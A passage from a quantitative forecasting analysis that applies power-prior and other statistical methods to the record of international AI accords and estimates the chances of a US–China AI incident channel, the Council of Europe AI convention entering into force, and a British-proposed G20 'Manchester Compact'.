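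For constraints, the two finished cases are worth 1.3 if r is 0.5, and the estimate is 13 percent.

### Promises that are not yet due

Eight outputs are not yet due, and the simplest treatment is to leave them out of the success rate until they are. Counting them as failures would cut the rate from 65 percent (13 of 20) to 46 percent (13 of 28), even though none of the eight has missed its deadline.

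Recording each result as soon as it is known biases the early record toward success, because a promise can be kept before its deadline but can rarely be broken before then. The AI record already contains one such early success, since three signatories of the Council of Europe convention have declared how they will treat companies. It is safer to enter every result on the promise's due date, whether the promise was kept or broken.

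The short record is a bigger problem for estimating whether accords stay active. The starting rate was a 55 percent chance that an accord would still be active in its fifth year, but no AI accord will have existed for five years until the end of October 2028, so there are no finished cases with which to update it. The estimate for an individual accord can still rise, because one that has lasted three years has fewer years left in which to fail. If accords become inactive at a steady pace, a 55 percent chance of lasting five years implies about a 79 percent chance for one that is still active after three, as Bletchley's scientific report and summits are.

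### What it means that no accord has collapsed

Eight of the thirteen accords are more than 21 months old, and no government has formally ended any of them. It would be easy to conclude that AI accords are durable. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, written for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, gives the highest true rate that remains compatible with zero events at 95 percent confidence:

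upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With eight accords, the upper limit on the collapse rate is 31 percent. If each accord had a 31 percent chance of collapsing in its first 21 months, all eight would survive about one time in twenty. On this evidence, a forecaster can rule out a collapse rate of 50 percent, but not one of 25 percent.

Even that limit assumes that the accords' outcomes are independent. Treaty exits tend to come in waves. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, with peaks during global transitions such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Eight accords that survived the same calm period may therefore be only a little more informative than one. If they are equivalent to 3.2 independent cases, the limit rises to 61 percent.

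The follow-up has also been short. The eight accords have existed for a combined total of about 20 years. Treating each of those years as a separate case gives a collapse rate of up to 14 percent a year, which compounds to up to 53 percent over five years.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before accepting a report of zero events. A report that no government has abandoned an accord is hard to trust, because a government can drop a declaration without formally leaving it.

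### Update or replace?

Forecasters can update the historical rate on the AI record, use the AI record alone, or choose something in between, depending on how much weight they give the older agreements. Those who disagree about the older agreements sometimes argue as if only the first two options existed. In 2000, the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed a method called the power prior, which makes the weight explicit.

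It starts from the historical likelihood, meaning how probable the old results would be under each possible true rate. The forecaster raises that likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 1 pools the old cases fully with the new ones, a power of 0 discards them, and anything in between keeps them at a discount. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* applies the method to a trial in children that borrows from an earlier trial in adults. For a success rate, the calculation amounts to multiplying the old successes and failures by the power, here written d:

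prior = Beta(a + d × old successes, b + d × old failures)

In this formula, a and b describe what the forecaster believed before seeing the data. If the homeowner had no such belief, both are close to zero. The power, d, is the weight she gives the city's record. With d at 1, she counts all 400 of the city's kitchens in full and estimates 40 percent. With d at 0.025, the 400 count as ten, and her estimate is again 54 percent. With d at 0, she counts only the builder's three kitchens and estimates 100 percent, though three kitchens are too few to justify that estimate.

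The table applies this to outputs, using a history of 160 cases, the number of individual scores for the 2025 G7 summit, at the starting rate of 60 percent. The last column uses the same number of cases at 50 percent, with the invented record of one success in eight counted as 3.2 cases.

| Power | Historical cases kept | AI outputs | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (replace) | 0 | 65% | 12.5% |
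| 0.0625 | 10 | 62% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 40 | 61% | 47% |
| 1 (pool fully) | 160 | 60% | 49% |

For outputs, choosing between updating and replacing the historical rate currently makes little difference, because every setting gives an estimate between 60 and 65 percent. The choice would matter a great deal if the AI record had resembled the invented one.

For constraints, the short record can't really replace the historical rate. The record alone, with no successes in 1.3 cases, gives an estimate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives 30 percent. Almost all of the difference comes from the imaginary cases. A forecaster who discards the history of limits on behaviour therefore has to rely on an arbitrary starting point, and the studies of older treaties provide a better one.

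### The case for each end of the scale

The best argument for a low power is that AI differs from the subjects of older agreements in ways that affect compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects governments to change their assessment of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy fields. A promise that suits a government when it signs may therefore stop suiting it within a year or two. Finke also finds that no single older field matches AI. Proposals to limit AI resemble nuclear and biological arms control in the size of the danger, and environmental agreements in the economic benefits that countries would forgo.

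Finke is writing about a possible agreement to cap the computing power used to train AI, so the argument applies mainly to constraints. It is much weaker for outputs such as reports, because governments have long commissioned them and the speed at which models improve has little effect on whether a secretariat can publish one on time.

The argument for a high power is that the AI record is small enough for one family to change the rate a lot. If the UN had missed its five deadlines, the rate for outputs would have been 40 percent instead of 65. The older record also covers situations that haven't yet arisen under AI accords. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of international security agreements, found that the lack of formal verification in the Biological Weapons Convention had allowed states to break it. AI declarations have no formal verification either, but nobody could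 learn its importance from only three years of them.

History can also mislead in the other direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that cites precedents for its articles, states that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work for AI. That is a reason to give the old cases less weight without ignoring them.

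A middle setting seems right for both types of promise. The case for a lower setting is stronger for constraints, but a forecaster who chooses one should widen the range around 15 percent and not let two failures pull the estimate towards zero.

### Choosing the power

Comparing the old record with the new one is not enough to choose the power, as Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show for two data sets in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. They took two trials of the drug fidaxomicin in which the outcome of interest occurred in 71.5 and 70.9 percent of patients, and treated every power between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. This close match hardly changed their view of the power. Even an exact match and an unlimited number of new patients would only have raised its average from 0.5 to 0.6.

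Pawel and colleagues explain that two trials give only two observations of how much trials differ, however many patients each one has. A forecaster with one historical record and one AI record is in the same position. Strong disagreement between the records can push the power, which sets how much weight the historical record gets, towards zero, but agreement can't push it close to one. Pawel and colleagues suggest several remedies, including setting the power by judging how similar the two settings are.

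Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, offers a formula to guide that judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, with N historical cases:

best power = 1 / (2 × N × D + 1)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the old and new rates are, and is zero when they are equal. The history is never worth more than 1 / (2D) cases, however large N becomes. In Reznik's calculations, 1,000 historical cases with a success rate of 45 percent are worth about 91 cases when the current rate is 50 percent. If the historical rate is 30 percent instead, they are worth six.

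In that last example, using all 1,000 at full weight makes the expected prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, about 21 times as large as it is with the best power. Small mistakes in choosing the power add little error by comparison, so a rough guess at D is good enough.

Under the formula, a weight of 10 assumes that the true rate for AI outputs differs from the historical 60 percent by about 15 points in either direction. With a gap of that size, 160 historical cases are worth nine or ten. History should get more weight if the expected gap is only five points, and less if it is 30. Reznik derived the general result for situations with far more new data than borrowed data, and AI accords have the reverse, so the formula is only a guide here.

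Some of the history deserves a larger discount than the rest. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for clinical trials, describes versions of the power prior that give each source its own power. A forecaster could reasonably give a higher power to the G7's recent digital scores than to its economic targets of the 1970s, after allowing for the Toronto researchers' lenient rules.

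Several kinds of evidence should change the power. The most direct would be a large gap between the AI record and the older one, but eight effective cases are too few to reliably detect a gap smaller than about 34 percentage points. The success rate for AI outputs would have to fall below roughly 26 percent or rise above 94 percent to make the difference clear. Evidence about causes may arrive sooner. If researchers showed that governments kept older promises mainly because inspectors could catch violations, those cases would deserve less weight for an AI accord without inspectors.

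News about AI capabilities should not change the power for outputs unless it affects the people who have to deliver them. The estimate for constraints would rise from 13 to 20 percent if one accord clearly led to a published limit that was new to its parties, and the case was independent of the earlier ones.

### How much the choices matter

*Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests trying several fixed powers to see how much the answer depends on them. The same check is useful for every other choice in the calculation. The main estimates below use a weight of 10, an r of 0.5, and the average family size as k. Each later row differs from the main estimates only in the change it describes, with the effective sample size recalculated where the cases change.

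| Choice | What changes | Outputs | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 13 of 20 outputs; none of two constraints | 62% | 13% |
| Coding | Strict: the four doubtful outputs count as partly delivered; the convention counts as a failed constraint | 53% | 13% |
| Coding | Lenient: each partly delivered output counts as half a success; the Seoul promise to withhold models counts as a success | 69% | 19% |
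| Coding | Unfinished promises count as failures | 54% | 13% |
| Weight | 2 instead of 10 | 64% | 9% |
| Weight | 50 instead of 10 | 61% | 15% |
| Starting rate | Bottom of the plausible range: 40% and 5% | 51% | 4% |
| Starting rate | Top of the plausible range: 80% and 35% | 73% | 31% |
| Dependence | All cases independent | 63% | 13% |
| Selection | Without the UN accords | 57% | 13% |
| Selection | Bletchley and Seoul only | 58% | 14% |
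| Selection | With five later G7 texts on the Hiroshima code, all scored as delivered | 65% | 13% |

The starting rate matters most for both types of promise, followed by the coding. The weight and the correlation matter least. A forecaster should therefore reread the promises and the studies of older agreements before refining the formula.

Outputs stay at least 40 points ahead of constraints in every row. The starting rates were already 45 points apart, so little of that gap comes from the AI record. The record is consistent with the gap, but two failed constraints would be unsurprising even if the true rate for constraints were 40 percent.

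The effects of coding and starting rate can also add up. Strict coding with the lowest starting rate gives 42 percent for outputs, and lenient coding with the highest gives 80 percent, which is almost the same range the forecaster began with.

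## Forecasting the next accord, step by step

After three years of AI accords, a forecaster's updated rates of follow-through are 62 percent for a promised output and 13 percent for a constraint. These are averages, so forecasting a single accord also requires an exactly worded question and some adjustment for the specific case. The three questions below were open on 5 December 2026.

| Question | Deadline | What settles it |
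|---|---|---|
| Will the American and Chinese governments both have confirmed that their AI incident channel is operating? | 31 December 2027 | Official statements from each government |
| Will the Council of Europe's AI convention have entered into force? | 31 December 2027 | The Treaty Office register, treaty number 225 |
| Will at least 15 G20 members adopt Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", and will it contain a behavioural constraint that outsiders can check within a year? | 31 December 2027 | The published text and its list of supporters |

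The adjustments are judgements, stated in percentage points so that readers can substitute their own. Each range shows how far another forecaster could reasonably differ on the same evidence.

### The US–China incident channel

A channel is an output, so the estimate starts at 62 percent.

| Reason | Change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Updated rate for outputs | | 62% |
| Two governments have to act | −10 | 52% |
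| Both presidents back the channel and meet often | +8 | 60% |
| No public staffing plan or definition of an incident | −5 | 55% |
| Disputes over chips and tariffs | −5 | 50% |
| Both governments have to confirm it in public | −10 | 40% |

When several governments or companies owed an output, they delivered it in full in only four of 11 cases. That record would justify a bigger first deduction, but only two governments are involved here. Trump and Xi also have another chance to press their officials for progress, since they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

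The design was still unfinished in November. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no shared understanding of how to respond to one. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. Settling those points requires technical staff and some trust, and Kyle Chan of Brookings warned in the same article that distrust could slow the talks.

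Trade disputes could hold them back too. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente.

The last deduction comes from the wording of the question. An official account of a test call or a real alert counts, but a statement that the governments "will establish" the channel doesn't. If Washington confirms the channel and Beijing stays silent, the answer is no, even if the line works. The deduction is only ten points because China's State Council confirmed the September agreement within a day of the White House, in nearly the same words.

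The forecast is 40 percent, with a range of 20 to 60. The chance that the channel will exist is about ten points higher.

### The Council of Europe convention

The output rate applies only loosely here, because entry into force is a legal event and no signatory promised to ratify by a given date. Earlier conventions offer a second starting point. The AI convention will be almost 40 months old at the end of 2027, and two of the three earlier conventions were in force by that age. Because three cases are so few, the calculation adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives three in five, or 60 percent. This is so close to the output rate that the choice hardly matters, and the estimate again starts at 62 percent.

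The ratification count matters far more. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty record still showed one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs four more by 31 August 2027 to take effect that year. The cybercrime convention had four ratifications at the same age. Being this far behind lowers the forecast by 45 points, to 17.

At least three of the next four must come from Council of Europe members. If the four were drawn at random from the 20 states that have signed, the chance of that would be about 75 percent, which lowers the estimate by another four points. Switzerland has the clearest public plan but looks unlikely to ratify before 2028, which lowers the estimate by five more. That leaves 8 percent, with a range of 3 to 20.

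Deductions this large should be checked by another method. If states started ratifying at random after none did in the first two years, averaging one every three months, the chance of four or more ratifications by the end of August would be about 35 percent. At one every six months, it would be about 7 percent. To put the chance much above 20 percent, a forecaster would have to expect a sudden rush of ratifications.

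Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania all signed between December 2025 and June 2026. This enlarges the pool of states that can ratify, but these four will probably not be among the first to do so because they signed so recently.

### What Britain wants from the Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and host its leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants them to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety there. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

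- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was more specific on the third point when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He suggested that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also called the principles "the start of a conversation", so they are a negotiating position rather than a draft. The British AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

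Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. That order makes agreement a little harder to reach, because Britain will be asking other countries to accept limits it has not yet put into its own law.

The best evidence of American and Chinese views dates from 19 November, before Burnham set out the guardrails. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, and in July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Xi's words are close to Burnham's first guardrail, but they are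 not an endorsement of the Compact. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered Burnham's proposal in *Le PM britannique exhorte les nations à maintenir l'IA sous contrôle humain* (2026) without giving a Chinese government position.

### Three stages for the Compact

A Compact can limit anyone's behaviour only if governments adopt it, the text contains a checkable constraint, and the parties observe that constraint. The probability for each of these stages assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded.

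The agreed text would be an output, so the estimate for its adoption starts at the 62 percent rate for outputs. It drops 10 points because the record behind that rate leaves out negotiations that collapsed. It rises 20 points because a host can weaken a text until enough governments accept it, and the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits all ended with an agreed text. It drops another 10 points because the United States opposes global rules. The final estimate is therefore 62 percent, or roughly 60, with a range of 40 to 80.

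That figure depends on the threshold of 15 members. The G20 normally works by consensus, so a single government could keep the Compact out of the leaders' declaration, but Britain could still publish it separately with the countries that agreed. If the question required both the United States and China to support the Compact, 30 percent would be a more sensible forecast.

For the second stage, the relevant fact is that none of the thirteen accords contains a behavioural constraint that outsiders could check within a year. The thirteen belong to five families and are worth about seven independent cases. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, the starting rate is:

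(0 + 1) / (7.2 + 2) = 0.11

Burnham's third guardrail adds ten points because it would require developers to admit independent experts by a set date, a constraint that outsiders could check. Incident reports would only be an output. The estimate then drops five points because a text for so many governments tends to be vague. That gives about 15 percent, with a range of 5 to 30.

The third stage starts from the updated rate for constraints, 13 percent, which is the chance that the parties bring into force a published rule that is new to them. Governments that had accepted a checkable limit would probably be more serious than most, which adds ten points. But they would have only one year, until 28 November 2028, instead of the two years that the 13 percent rate allows, which subtracts five points and gives 18 percent.

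| Stage | Chance, if the earlier stages succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15 G20 members adopt the Compact | 60% | 60% |
| It contains a checkable constraint | 15% | 9% |
| The parties observe the constraint within a year | 18% | 1.6% |

The forecast for the question as worded is 9 percent (range 3 to 20). For a constraint that the parties then observe, it is a little under 2 percent (range 0.5 to 5).

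The overall chance of success shrinks with every stage, so even three stages with an 80 percent chance each would all succeed only about half the time. Most readers would probably have guessed a higher overall figure, because adoption gets the headlines and it is easy to start from its 60 percent and subtract only a little for the other stages. The first two stages also conflict, because the easiest way for Britain to win over a reluctant government is to soften the wording, which makes the Compact less likely to limit anybody.

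Multiplying probabilities can also make a forecast too low. A forecaster who splits an event into ten stages and forgets that success at one makes the next more likely can make almost anything look impossible. The third stage therefore gets 18 percent here rather than 13.

### Errors that the AI record invites

It is easy to mistake a launch for delivery. The CBS News headline *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) is accurate, but someone who remembers only that the two countries have a channel would put the first forecast near 100 percent. The gap between launch and delivery can be large. Six months after the launch of the second version of the Hiroshima reporting scheme, most of the organisations named at the launch had still not reported.

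Forecasters can also count one pledge several times. Burnham had already pledged in September to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A prime minister is about equally likely to repeat such a pledge whether or not he will get a deal, so its repetition in November is almost no evidence about the outcome. The four guardrails were new information and justify a separate adjustment, but only one, even if five news reports cover the same speech.

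A dramatic summit can distract forecasters from the record of past outcomes, but its output adds only one case to that record. If the Miami meeting produced an output that was independent of earlier ones and both governments delivered it in full, the general rate for outputs would rise from 62 to 64 percent. If the output failed completely, the rate would fall to 59 percent. Handshakes and walkouts may matter more in forecasting that particular accord.

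The last error is to settle a question using only one side's account. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military AI comes from Scott Bessent. The Chinese government published Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) on the day of the meeting. It includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but doesn't mention a military agreement or the incident channel. Bessent may well be right, since such summaries leave things out. But a question about whether the two countries had agreed would resolve as "yes" under the American account and, at best, "not shown" under the Chinese one. Whoever writes the question should decide before the summit whether one account is enough.

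### What should change the forecasts

The table gives the new estimate after each piece of news, taken on its own.

| Forecast | News | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Channel, 40% | The presidents repeat that they will set it up | 40% |
| | Either government names the office that will run it | 50% |
| | One government says it is operating | 60% |
| | Neither has named an office by the end of June 2027 | 25% |
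| | Either suspends the AI dialogue | 15% |
| Convention, 8% | One member state ratifies by the end of January 2027 | 15% |
| | Two member states ratify by the end of April | 25% |
| | Nobody else ratifies by the end of April | 1% |
| Compact adopted, 60% | The United States says it will support the text | 75% |
| | The United States says it will stay out | 50% |
| | The AI Security Institute misses its Miami deadline | 55% |
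| Compact adopted with a checkable constraint, 9% | A draft makes developers admit independent experts by a set date | 20% |
| | A draft only "encourages" and "welcomes" | 2% |

If the AI Security Institute publishes its standards on time, the forecast for adoption should rise by at most one percentage point, because Britain can publish them alone and governments have kept nearly all the promises they could keep without others. A strong draft would raise the fourth forecast only to 20 percent, because it would also make adoption harder.

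If the register still shows fewer than the required ratifications at the end of 31 August 2027, four months before the deadline, the forecast for the convention question should go to zero.
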